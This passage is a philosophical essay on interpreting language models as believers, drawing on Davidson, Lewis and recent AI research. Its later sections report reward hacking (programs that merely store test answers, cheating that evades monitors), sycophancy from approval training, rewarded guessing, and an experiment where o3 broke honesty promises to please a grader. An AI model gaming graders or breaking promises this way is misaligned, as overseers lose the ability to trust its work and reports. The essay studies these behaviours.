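Davidson compared such alternatives to the Fahrenheit and centigrade scales, and concluded that there are facts about meaning, which can be stated in several ways. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet we don't conclude that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation is different because the choice between translations would remain open even if we knew the whole truth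 about nature.

The comparison with temperature works well for Rome, since an interpreter can convert one reading into the other without treating the speaker any differently. It works less well for Davidson's example of someone who calls emeralds "blue". As with the yawl, the speaker may use the word differently or be mistaken. Davidson thought the interpreter could choose either reading as long as she stuck to it, but she could often find out more by asking the speaker to match an emerald to a lawn or a clear sky. The comparison fails for the coffee, because a landlady who wants to be kind must know whether to offer the lodger a cup.

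### One list of a machine's beliefs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers try to interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. One aim is *thought logging*, which would turn a system's internal processes into a running record of what it believes, wants and intends. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a talk for a 2026 conference, argues that indeterminacy threatens this aim. If incompatible sets of attitudes satisfy every constraint equally well, there is no single record to recover, and the log will depend partly on choices the interpreter made beforehand. It concludes that researchers must either give up interpretivism or justify constraints strict enough to allow only one set of attitudes.

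The danger is real if the interpreter has only behaviour and no constraints, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows. But the absurd readings in that result violate charity. The alternative readings of "Rome" do satisfy it, though the differences between them hardly matter. A log would be seriously arbitrary only if two readings satisfied charity equally well and still disagreed about something important. The talk's abstract contains no example of this. Dennett's case of Ella comes closest, because her two interpreters do equally well overall but disagree about whether she will kill herself. If a machine behaved as unpredictably as Ella, the log could record only what the best readings had in common. Chalmers also allows the interpreter to use evidence from inside the machine, as Lewis did with Karl.

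Experimenters can test the same program in far more situations than a person would tolerate, which rules out many interpretations of its behaviour. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt about agents that keep succeeding when someone changes how the things around them affect one another. A thermostat isn't such an agent, because it controls the temperature only while the heating works in the usual way. If an agent is told of each change and still does nearly as well as possible, an interpreter can use its behaviour to work out an approximate model of the causes and effects that matter to it. The closer the agent comes to perfect performance, the more accurate this model is.

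This is a mathematical counterpart to the argument that successful agents must have many true beliefs, and it also requires the interpreter to know what counts as success. For example, if she thought the lodger hated coffee, she would count every jar he found as a failure.

An interpreter who can assume that an agent acts on some model of the world still can't always predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate bounds on an agent's behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it. Within those bounds, different beliefs that all fit the agent's past behaviour can lead it to act differently in the new environment.

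## Whether being interpretable as a believer makes a language model one

Interpretivists think that a system has beliefs and desires if, and only if, attributing them explains its behaviour well. Once an interpreter has successfully predicted a machine's behaviour by attributing beliefs to it, they think there is nothing more to find out about whether it has them. On this view, if attributing beliefs and desires to language models explains their behaviour well, then language models have them.

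Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that a good explanation of behaviour must give predictions that are accurate enough, cover many different circumstances and are easy to work out. We can't explain an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground, because we can tell when it has this desire only by watching it fall. But if a woman desires coffee, we can predict that she won't want more after several cups and that she may well want some tomorrow.

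If someone tells a language model that Lu is a professor of French history, it will say that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. In principle, its training and its billions of numerical settings explain every word, but nobody could use them to predict the answer. We can predict it easily by assuming that the model believes what it was told about Lu and knows what professors do. This works even when the belief is false. If the model makes up the claim that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. In Davidson's terms, the interpreter can still rely on coherence when correspondence fails.

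The philosopher Keith Frankish (2024) reports in *What are large language models doing?* that an early version of ChatGPT told him Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It also said that Balzac wasn't in Rome that day, that his bride was in Berdychiv too, and that a reader called Sally should go there to see where her favourite author was married. An interpreter could have predicted the gist of all these answers from the single belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. On another trial, the model said he was married in Paris. Lederman and Mahowald would compare such lapses to slips of the tongue, which don't show that people have no beliefs. But if a model contradicted itself this badly about everything, they think an interpretivist should conclude that it believes nothing.

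### Marion Starlight

The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers a rival explanation, comparing language models to libraries and printing presses. A photocopied biography of Shakespeare refers to him because the biographer did, even though the photocopier has no beliefs. Lederman and Mahowald show that this idea can also cover new sentences. If a simple program swaps the names in sentences people have written and prints "Plato was born in 1564", the sentence is false but meaningful, because its words and structure both come from people.

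They think the idea works less well for names that a model invents, which they call the *novel reference problem*. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, was involved in the committee that oversaw the Reign of Terror, grew paranoid and was executed. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but it can't have borrowed this reference from human text if nobody had ever called him that. In a stronger version, the thing named is also new, because the model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names its parts and describes the picture using those names.

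On the standard theory, which comes from Kripke, someone who introduces a name must intend to refer to something with it. This explains the example easily if the model intended to refer to Robespierre. Otherwise the reference has to come from a human being's intentions, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four candidates:

- The people who rated the model's answers in training. But a model that never had this training could probably do the task too.
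- The model's makers. A thermometer can report a temperature that no one has ever thought about, because its makers meant its readings to stand for temperatures. But a team might build the same language model only to measure how probable sentences are.
- The user. But a random text generator could have produced the same prompt by chance.
- The reader. But if a frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rained, listeners could learn about the next day's weather from it, and it still wouldn't be using an English word.

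These replies rely on the judgment that the invented name would still refer to someone in rather strange circumstances, which not everyone will share. Lederman and Mahowald have some sympathy for the view that the names a model invents mean nothing, even if the rest of what it writes is meaningful. They claim only that the problem is some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions.

The model also may not have had anyone particular in mind. Readers identify Robespierre much as Wilson's interpreter identified Caesar, by looking for the person who best fits the description. But Saint-Just sat on the same committee and was guillotined on the same day, so most of the description fits him too. An experimenter could stop the model after its first sentence and ask it repeatedly, each time from that point, who Marion Starlight is. If the answers varied, there would be little reason to say that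 the model had intended to refer to Robespierre when it introduced the name.

### What "bat" means

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the assumption that a language model's outputs mean anything. They argue that words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she sees the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally takes her to mean that, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most of us would still call it false, because she meant the animal. An interpreter who chose the reading that made her statement true would therefore misunderstand her. They extend the point to all words, since any string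 of marks could have endlessly many meanings, and something has to connect the speaker with the conventions of one language. The speaker's intention needn't be conscious, as long as Sita's thought about a flying animal explains why she said "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that there is no fact about what a language model's words mean. Software first breaks text into pieces that often aren't words, and gives each piece a number that is the same whatever the piece means. Training teaches the model to predict pieces, and chance partly determines which piece it produces next. So even if a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal and can fly, on their view there is no fact about whether "bat" means the animal. They say we pretend that a competent speaker wrote the sentence, and choose the reading most likely to teach us something. They call the result "ersatz meaning".

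The point about numbers is weaker than it looks because, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the number only determines where the model starts. Each piece begins with a fixed list of numbers, which the model then revises, layer by layer, using the other words. "Bat" can therefore end up with different lists after "cricket" and after "furry". If this difference affects what the model writes next, it does part of what Sita's thought does for her. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that neither list is *about* animals or cricket, but their argument would then depend on the claim that a model's internal states represent nothing outside it, which Goldstein and Levinstein dispute.

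Other philosophers reply that words can have meaning without a mind to supply it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the example of Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano because she got the name from people who used it to refer to him. Language models also got their words from people who used them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do. Kripke pointed out that someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't referring to the emperor.

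Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever don't require even this intention. They hold that a name used by a system can refer to whatever was the main source of the information the system associated with that name in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a chatbot telling a customer called Muhammad his credit score might then be referring to a famous boxer rather than the customer. Cappelen and Dever could avoid this result by also counting the information in the conversation, though they mention only training in their principle.

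This kind of reply works best for words with a history, so it helps little with Marion Starlight. It also shows that the questions of meaning and belief are partly separate. A model's words might mean something even if it believes nothing. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein point out that someone who recites French sentences phonetically has plenty of beliefs, whether or not the sentences mean anything when she says them.

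### Stable enough to have goals

An interpretivist also has to find desires in the model. Goldstein and Levinstein use Robert Stalnaker's account, on which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if her beliefs were true. They ask whether a model's writing is stable enough that the best explanation of it is that the model is promoting goals. They don't think it matters that most of its actions consist of writing, since a person who could act only through text could still have beliefs and desires.

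Some of Goldstein and Levinstein's evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An earlier experiment found that ChatGPT running on GPT-3 offered more if it had already played the second role. With GPT-4 its offers didn't change, but it asked for less as the second player if it had already made the offers. Goldstein and Levinstein take this to suggest that the models can reason strategically about other players. The changes could also be a sign of instability, since having played the other role doesn't affect the rules or the money at stake.

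They consider instability the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. A small change in a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see the answers as means to one end. One reply is that each conversation involves a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem another agent wrote yesterday. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind all the answers, and that the model sometimes says what it doesn't believe. The second reply needs independent support, because an interpreter could explain almost any answer as an attempt to please someone, just as she could explain anything the lodger did by choosing a suitable desire.

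*Agents*, language models connected to tools such as web browsers and code editors, provide better evidence. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) describes an early example from Smallville, a simulated town. A text file gave one character the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character met and invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers. Little besides the goal connects these conversations.

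Agents have advanced a great deal since then and now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, dividing the work into parts, running tests and changing the plan when something fails. Goldstein and Levinstein call this "striking new evidence" but still consider the question open, because the user sets the agent's goal, the agent typically starts each session with no memory of the last, and its behaviour may come from a mix of competing tendencies that different stages of training produced.

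Their first two reasons don't seem very strong. An employee can want to finish a report that her manager assigned, and a man who forgets everything overnight still has beliefs during the day. Some systems also keep memories between sessions. The patchwork is a more serious problem. An agent that works towards one result through hundreds of steps is stable in the way a goal requires, at least for that task. But this doesn't show that it would pursue the same result if the user had worded the request differently, or that it has any goals that outlast the task. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest measuring how a model's strategies in games change with the wording of the prompt.

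### Cognitively rich, conatively bankrupt

Frankish accepts that ChatGPT has millions of beliefs but thinks it has only one basic desire. He follows Dennett in attributing the desires a system ought to have, given its needs. People want to inform, warn and comfort one another because they depend on cooperation. Informing people doesn't meet any need of a language model, so Frankish sees no reason to say that it wants to inform us.

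Frankish compares ChatGPT to a chess computer. We predict the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to play chess, without supposing that it enjoys the game or wants to pass the time. Similarly, he thinks ChatGPT wants only to play the "chat game", in which the player receives text and has to give a response that would count as cooperative between people, meaning one that is informative enough, well supported, relevant and clear. On his account, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Berdychiv because it believed this and believed that saying so was a good move, not because it was trying to tell him anything.

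One could object that a player of this game needs beliefs only about sentences, such as that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good thing to write. Frankish suspects that the two interpretations would give the same predictions, and if so, he sees no real difference between them. He doesn't credit ChatGPT with the goal of predicting the next word, because an interpreter would then need such detailed beliefs about word sequences that she couldn't predict anything in practice.

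We could also interpret people as playing the chat game if we knew only what they said. Frankish says we don't interpret them this way because their speech is part of a much larger, mostly non-linguistic pattern of behaviour. This answer works well for the chatbots he was writing about. But an agent that edits files, runs a program and tries again when the program crashes is doing more than producing suitable replies. By Frankish's reasoning, we should also say it wants the program to work if this helps us predict what it does.

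### The Body run from Mars

Christopher Peacocke devised a case in 1983 to show that no amount of suitable behaviour is enough for belief. As Byrne describes it, the Body is a human body without a brain, which a computer on Mars controls by radio. The computer follows a vast but finite list of conditionals, each stating what a typical human being would do given a particular history and present stimulus. The Body therefore behaves exactly as a person would. Peacocke says it is "just a Martian marionette" and has no beliefs or desires.

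Byrne finds this verdict debatable. The distance from Mars shouldn't matter, because we could shrink the computer and put it inside the skull. The Martians shouldn't matter either. If The Body lacks beliefs because other thinkers control it, an interpreter must first establish that the Martians think, and they might be marionettes of the Venusians. Setting Mars and the Martians aside leaves a body with an unusual kind of brain, and an interpretivist can say that it has beliefs.

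But many people will still think that a list of prepared responses isn't a mind. Williams said this about a creature run by a lookup table, an example that the philosopher Ned Block made famous. Interpretivists can accept this by adopting what the philosopher William Child calls *supplemented* interpretivism, which says that being interpretable as a believer is enough only if certain background conditions hold. One condition could be that the behaviour doesn't come from a list. The interpreter would then have to know something about what is inside the subject. This seems a reasonable requirement, but accepting it means giving up the claim that belief requires only a pattern of behaviour.

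A language model would probably meet this condition, because it can't contain a list of replies to every possible prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 pieces allows 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible prompts of 100 pieces. No model has anywhere near enough parameters to store that many replies, so it must produce most of them by some more general method, though that method might still be too unlike thinking to count.

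Byrne rejects interpretivism for a different reason. Suppose a walker glimpses a rabbit, gives no sign of it and soon forgets. She believed there was a rabbit ahead, but nobody could discover this from anything she did. An interpreter would have to know what she would have said if asked at that moment. With a language model, an experimenter can find out what it would have said by returning to an earlier point in a conversation and asking a different question. Byrne's objection is therefore less of a problem for interpreting language models than people.

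### Machines, roleplayers and minimal agents

In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) divides the possible views into three. On the *mindless machines* view, it is both false and inappropriate to say that a language model believes anything. People often defend this view by saying that a model only predicts the next word. Shevlin replies that one system can have several correct descriptions. For instance, it can be true both that a person is checking whether a room is too cold and that her nerves are comparing signals from warm and cold sensors.

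Shevlin thinks that how a system works matters more for some mental states than for others. People who report no mental images can still do tasks that others do by picturing things, such as judging whether one shape is a rotated copy of another. We say they do these tasks without imagery because the concept of imagery is partly about how the mind does something. Shevlin calls such concepts "deep" and thinks pain and nausea are deep too. He calls belief and desire "shallow" because we usually attribute them from a stable pattern of behaviour, so it is easier to see how a machine could have them.

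On the *mere roleplayers* view, we can talk about a chatbot's beliefs as we talk about the beliefs of a character in a play. This fits what chatbots say about themselves, as when a version of Claude that Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. But when an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own beliefs and intentions explain what the character does. Shevlin argues that the roleplay view needs a similar explanation for chatbots, especially when a model keeps a consistent character while searching the web and responding to new information. A defender could say that training explains this behavior without any beliefs. Shevlin thinks that was plausible for early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but is less plausible for current ones.

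He leans towards treating models as *minimal cognitive agents*, with beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps few other mental states. He suggests that belief comes in degrees in several respects, such as how well it responds to evidence, how widely it combines with other beliefs and how much emotion it involves. People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a relative, but often don't ask where the relative has gone, so their state resembles belief only in some ways. A language model's belief about Balzac might combine with far more beliefs than anything in a chess computer, yet involve no emotion.

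Chalmers's term *quasi-belief* lets an interpreter avoid choosing among these views. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. ChatGPT has quasi-beliefs about Balzac, and The Body quasi-believes everything a person in its place would believe. Interpretivists will say that quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Their opponents can use the term without agreeing, and can still apply charity to work out which quasi-beliefs a system has.

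### What depends on the answer

Whether a model has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs makes little difference to prediction. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many worries about AI safety assume that AI systems have goals. But a system that reliably acted as if it had a harmful goal would be just as dangerous as one that really had it. It matters more which attitudes the interpreter attributes, and how far the pattern extends. If Frankish is right, for example, someone who expects a chatbot to warn her because it cares about her is relying on a desire it doesn't have, and may trust it too much.

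Shevlin thinks the answer also affects design and law. A company could reasonably let its chatbot say that it believes something, but not that it is in pain. Courts may have to decide whether a model was being deceitful. Shevlin would have them apply the standards we use for one another, as long as the model's behaviour shows a stable pattern rather than one odd exchange.

The answer may matter most for moral status. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini consider three theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing is pleasure, agents may have none, though this depends on what pleasure is. If it is satisfying one's desires, an agent with desires can be better or worse off, and they argue that this doesn't require consciousness. If it is having goods such as knowledge and achievement, an agent might have some of those too. They think the possibility that AI systems have wellbeing is serious enough to change how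 we treat them, though they don't claim to have proved that any system does.

This argument requires a stronger kind of desire than the interpretivist's. Dennett allows that even a thermostat wants, in a very thin sense, to keep a room warm, but nobody thinks we harm it by opening a window. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the philosopher Chris Heathwood's stricter theory, on which only *genuine attraction* counts. A man who compulsively turns on every radio he sees, for example, is no better off for doing so. They suggest that an agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it chose the action by reasoning from its basic goals. But a chess program also chooses moves by working out which ones serve its goal, and few people would say that it is worse off when it loses. If a machine can easily count as having desires, we have less reason to think that frustrating them harms it.

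## What a different learning history does to the case for charity

The hiker could assume that the shepherd knew where the bogs were, because anyone who was wrong about them would keep sinking into them. Training also corrects a language model's mistakes, far more often than walking on a moor corrects a shepherd's. But what counts as a mistake changes from one stage of training to the next, and at some stages a model can succeed by producing something false.

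### What each stage rewards

In pretraining, a model succeeds when it gives a high probability to the next word in a text. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is that probability. Suppose 1,000 sentences in the training text begin "The capital of Australia is", and 800 continue with "Canberra" and 200 with "Sydney". A model that gives Canberra 80 per cent and Sydney 20 per cent has an average penalty of about 0.50. A model that gives Canberra 99 per cent and Sydney 1 per cent gives the right answer a higher probability, but its average penalty is also higher, at about 0.93.

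A model could do better than always predicting the correct capital or always predicting the popular mistake if it could use the rest of the text to identify which writers were likely to get the capital wrong. Distinguishing the capital from the mistake would help it do this. In pretraining, the truth is therefore useful only for predicting what people wrote, including their errors, jokes and lies.

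Developers then train the model to win human approval. As Goldstein and Levinstein put it, this stage teaches a model to "tell people what they want to hear". For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022, people compared pairs of answers, and a second program learned to predict which answers they would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted the language model to get high scores from that program. An answer's truth affects its score only as far as the people comparing answers can recognise it. If someone can't check two answers about the dose of a medicine, she will probably choose the clearer one.

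Truth matters more when a model works on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A model that is wrong about what a command does will write a program that fails. This kind of training is a growing part of a model's learning history. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) puts the number of practice environments at about a million and estimates that reinforcement learning now uses more computing power than pretraining. A model called Beam, for example, had just under four weeks of pretraining on 6,144 chips, then four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500.

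Even here a model can score well without doing what its developers wanted. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that models sometimes learn to cheat, and that penalising the cheating a monitor detects can teach them to cheat in ways it misses. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, but the tests use only three lists. A model could pass with a program that only stores the three right answers. To do this, it needs true beliefs about the tests but not about sorting.

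The way answers are scored can also lead a model to assert things it has no good reason to believe. The computer scientist Adam Kalai and his colleagues argued in September 2025 that scoring rewards confident guessing. If a right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a model with a 20 per cent chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right averages p − 3(1 − p) points, which is more than zero only when p is above 75 per cent.

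The animal that fled from every rustle was in a similar position, because false alarms did it little harm. But a student who guesses in an exam doesn't necessarily believe her answer. An interpreter who knows that a model learned under this kind of scoring should be slower to treat its confident statements as its beliefs.

### Evidence that consists of text

Lewis thinks an interpreter should attribute to a subject the beliefs that a sensible way of learning would produce from the subject's evidence. If a model's evidence is text, this often gives plausible results. A model whose training text ends in early 2024 should believe that Rishi Sunak is Britain's prime minister, because a sensible person who had read the same text and nothing since would believe it too. It shouldn't believe that Sherlock Holmes really lived in Baker Street, however often the text mentions his address, because other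 passages make clear that he is fictional.

Most people learned Australia's capital from something they heard or read, and we don't say that their beliefs are only about sentences. This counts against the objection that text is evidence only about text, and that the model should therefore get only beliefs such as that "Canberra" often follows "the capital of Australia is". But people had seen towns and met other people before they read about Canberra, and a model that learns from text alone has no such experience to start from.

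Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller devised in 2020. A very intelligent octopus listens in on the telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages, although it has never seen anything on land. Then one islander invents a catapult and describes it to the other. Bender and Koller claim that the octopus can't understand what a catapult is or predict how it works.

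Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the octopus could form hypotheses about what sort of world would produce such messages, though they have no firm opinion about the catapult. Scientists do much the same when they explain what they observe by positing things too small to see. On Lewis's rule, we should credit the octopus with whatever hypotheses a sensible learner could reach this way. It might work out that a catapult is to a stone as a bow is to an arrow, but it would have more trouble working out what any of these things is, because different sets of objects could be related in the same way. Many current models also learn from images, so this difficulty doesn't apply to all of them.

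Pretraining raises a more general problem for Lewis's rule, which separates a subject's evidence from the method by which he learns from it. Karl has a way of learning before he sees a bus, but a network whose settings are still random can't yet draw conclusions from what it reads. The training algorithm uses the text to build that ability, so the text isn't simply evidence for the model to consider. Lewis's rule leaves out the effects of training on how a person learns, but leaving out those effects for a language model would exclude nearly everything that pretraining does.

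The rule works much better for a single conversation, because the model already has settled ways of responding to what it reads. If a user writes that she has moved a file to another folder, any sensible method of forming beliefs leads to the belief that the file is there. An interpreter can attribute this belief to the model and predict that it will look in the new folder.

### Selected to predict

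Teleosemanticists don't need to separate evidence from method, because they ask only what function selection or learning gave a state. Unlike Swampman, who had no past, a language model has a long one that could give its states functions. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a kind of selection, because settings that reduce the error in a model's predictions tend to persist, as do traits that help an organism survive and reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas the training algorithm changes each setting in the direction that reduces error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes create a goal, and with it a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing that goal.

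The obvious objection is that pretraining selects only for predicting text, so whatever it produces in a model has no other function. This is one way to understand the claim by Bender and others (2021) that language models are "stochastic parrots". Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. For example, a model would predict the words of a physics textbook better if it had some grasp of physics. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leads to more surviving offspring, but hearts still have the function of pumping blood, because that is how they helped animals survive and reproduce.

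This reply shows that a model's states could have the function of representing something, but it leaves open what they represent. Philosophers have a similar problem with toads, which snap at small, dark, moving things because in the past these were often flies. Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. One could also say that it represents a fly, since only flies fed the toad's ancestors. Similarly, a model might have a state that makes "Canberra" more probable. That state reduced error whenever a writer was about to write "Canberra", and it would have done so even if every writer had been wrong about Australia's capital. So perhaps it represents only what people write.

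An interpreter has more reason to credit a model with a belief about the world if the model can use the same information in unrelated ways, and less if it only completes a familiar phrase. Suppose a model is in a certain state whenever a river has flooded, and this state helps it predict a news report, an insurance claim and a farmer's diary. These texts may have few words in common, but they are all about the flood, much as three different actions all needed the corkscrew to be in the drawer in order to succeed. The state's usefulness across such different texts strengthens the case that it represents the flood.

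### What the writers had learned

A model in pretraining has no direct contact with bogs, but many of the people who wrote about them did. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a causal chain of this kind, in which cats cause people to write about cats and the writing shapes the model's states. They borrow an example from the philosopher Dennis Stampe to show that the connection can be quite indirect. Falling air pressure causes both a storm and a barometer's reading, and we still take the reading to represent the storm, although neither causes the other.

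If so, the argument from success may apply to the model indirectly. Cooks stop using recipes that don't work, programmers correct code that crashes, and walkers complain about guidebooks that give wrong directions. Much of what people write has survived this sort of correction, so a model that learns to predict it can pick up true beliefs without itself facing the consequences of false ones.

But people also keep and copy writing for reasons other than its accuracy. Horoscopes have been popular for centuries although they don't predict anything, because few readers suffer enough from a bad one to stop reading them. The argument therefore supports charity towards the model on roughly the same subjects as towards the people who wrote the text. It gives more reason to expect true beliefs about where the ground on a moor is firm, because mistakes about that can hurt people, than about how the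 moor was formed.

The model is also at a disadvantage to human readers because it can't check what it reads against the world during pretraining. A walker with an outdated guidebook will discover that the footbridge has gone, but a model trained only to predict the guidebook does better by expecting the bridge. Later stages of training can partly make up for this. For instance, an agent that calls a function described in an old manual gets an error message if the programmers have since removed that function.

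### Breaking a promise to please a grader

The argument from success also requires the interpreter to know what the subject was trying to do. In reinforcement learning, an automatic *grader* scores the model's attempts. A model that aims at high scores behaves exactly like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

This is the belief-desire circle again. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to address it by changing a model's beliefs and checking whether its behaviour changed too. They used saved versions of o3, an OpenAI model, from different points in one run of reinforcement learning that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One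 copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and that OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then did coding tasks in which it had to choose between finishing the task and keeping an explicit promise to be honest.

| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents described a grader that rewards honesty |
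|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's honesty depended much more on what it thought the grader wanted.

The researchers set the grader against another authority because changing beliefs about only one authority at a time had caused a problem in their early trials. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leaders. When its documents described a European law requiring a certain style of code, the model reasoned that the leaders must support the law, and it adopted the style. Davidson would have expected something like this, since he held that beliefs depend on one another.

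Another experiment counts against the explanation that the later version had simply become better at acting on anything it had recently learned. It used 14 coding tests and trivial style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. As the run went on, o3 increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents set two of the other authorities against each other. The trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and because the tests involved coding, the model might behave differently in ordinary conversation.

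An interpreter who asked what she would do in o3's place would probably think about the promise and the person she had made it to. She would do better to imagine someone who had spent their whole life taking exams. The experiment also shows that the model's beliefs about the grader matter most for predicting what it will do. Højmark and colleagues deliberately made those beliefs false, but in ordinary training a false belief about the grader usually lowers the score. They note that models do make mistakes about whether there is a grader and what it rewards, and that further training typically reduces these mistakes.

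Training can make some traits more common than others, and *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by researchers from Apollo Research and three other groups, sets out a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures responsible. It predicts that if the amount of computing stays the same, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what will be rewarded. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts. If they all take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be reinforced only 10 times, but a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced 1,000 times. In the simplified mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, an online forum post, reward-seeking can become dominant in this way even if it is very rare at the start, provided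 the training is varied enough.

The same reasoning seems to apply to accurate beliefs about the task, which are also useful almost everywhere. If so, more varied training gives an interpreter more reason to think a model is right about whatever affects its score, but less reason to think it has the motives a person would have.

Developers can also choose what to reward. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, showed more of these traits in subjects the training hadn't covered. Results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data wasn't good enough or newer models had less room to improve. Rewarding truthfulness could make what a model says better evidence of what it believes, though it doesn't by itself make those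 beliefs true.

### Contents we lack

So far the interpreter has had to choose among beliefs that she can state in her own words. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that a machine might have beliefs that she cannot state. They imagine a town where people have begun to die younger and nobody knows why. An AI system searches medical records, weather reports, crime figures and much else, and finds a crucial factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. The factor may be a known parasite, but it may also be something that no combination of our words describes.

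Cappelen and Dever think that even a machine that writes English could be using our words to express contents of its own. Its words or states might also get their meaning in an unfamiliar way. An English name refers to a particular person partly because of how speakers use names, and we could have used them differently. GPT-3, an early language model, learned from web pages that a service called Common Crawl had collected. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the way Common Crawl selects and stores pages might help to determine what GPT-3 means by "snow is white".

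This could make it too easy to find meaning anywhere. Someone could claim that his pet rock is saying it's snowing, because in rocks meaning depends on where the quartz crystals are. Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone who proposes a new source of meaning has to explain how it could do what meaning does. They imagine an obscure system that helps run the world economy, whose outputs might stand for probabilities of strategies in certain games. We could reasonably accept this interpretation if it made the best sense of how well the system guides the economy. Judging an interpretation by whether it makes sense of the system's success is already a form of charity.

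A follower of Quine and Davidson might say that charity will always produce some translation, so no contents could be wholly beyond us. Cappelen and Dever reply that an interpreter might see that a machine was sorting things intelligently but find that none of her own categories matched its. They add that she might be unable to start, because charity needs beliefs, desires or rational action to work on, and the machine might have none.

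Only some versions of charity could reveal that something was missing. Suppose the system in the town flags 100 patients, and the closest English description, "has the parasite", is true of 70 of them. An interpreter who maximises truth will say that the system believes all 100 have the parasite and is wrong about 30. But suppose doctors devise a treatment by studying the flagged patients, and it helps the 30 as much as the 70 but helps no one else. Then the system was probably right about all 100, and the interpreter mistranslated its belief. An interpreter who looks at success can discover this before she has a word for what the patients share.

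She could define "gloobish" to mean whatever the machine picks out. But Cappelen and Dever point out that this definition gives her little more than a way of quoting the machine. To mean by the word what the machine means, she would need to be connected to that content in the right way, and the right way may be different for machines.

Cappelen and Dever argue only that alien contents are possible. They describe current systems as "fundamentally different, but not alien", since people built them to distinguish things we care about, such as ducks and tumours. A language model also has to predict how people use words, and sorting things as we do helps with that. Alien contents seem more likely in a system that learns from more records than a person could read, or from long practice at a task that people do badly.

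### Which versions still apply

A different learning history weakens the case for the principle of humanity most. The principle remains a good guide to how a language model will write, because pretraining rewards writing what people would write. But it is a much less reliable guide to why a model keeps or breaks a promise, and it can't identify mental contents that no human has.

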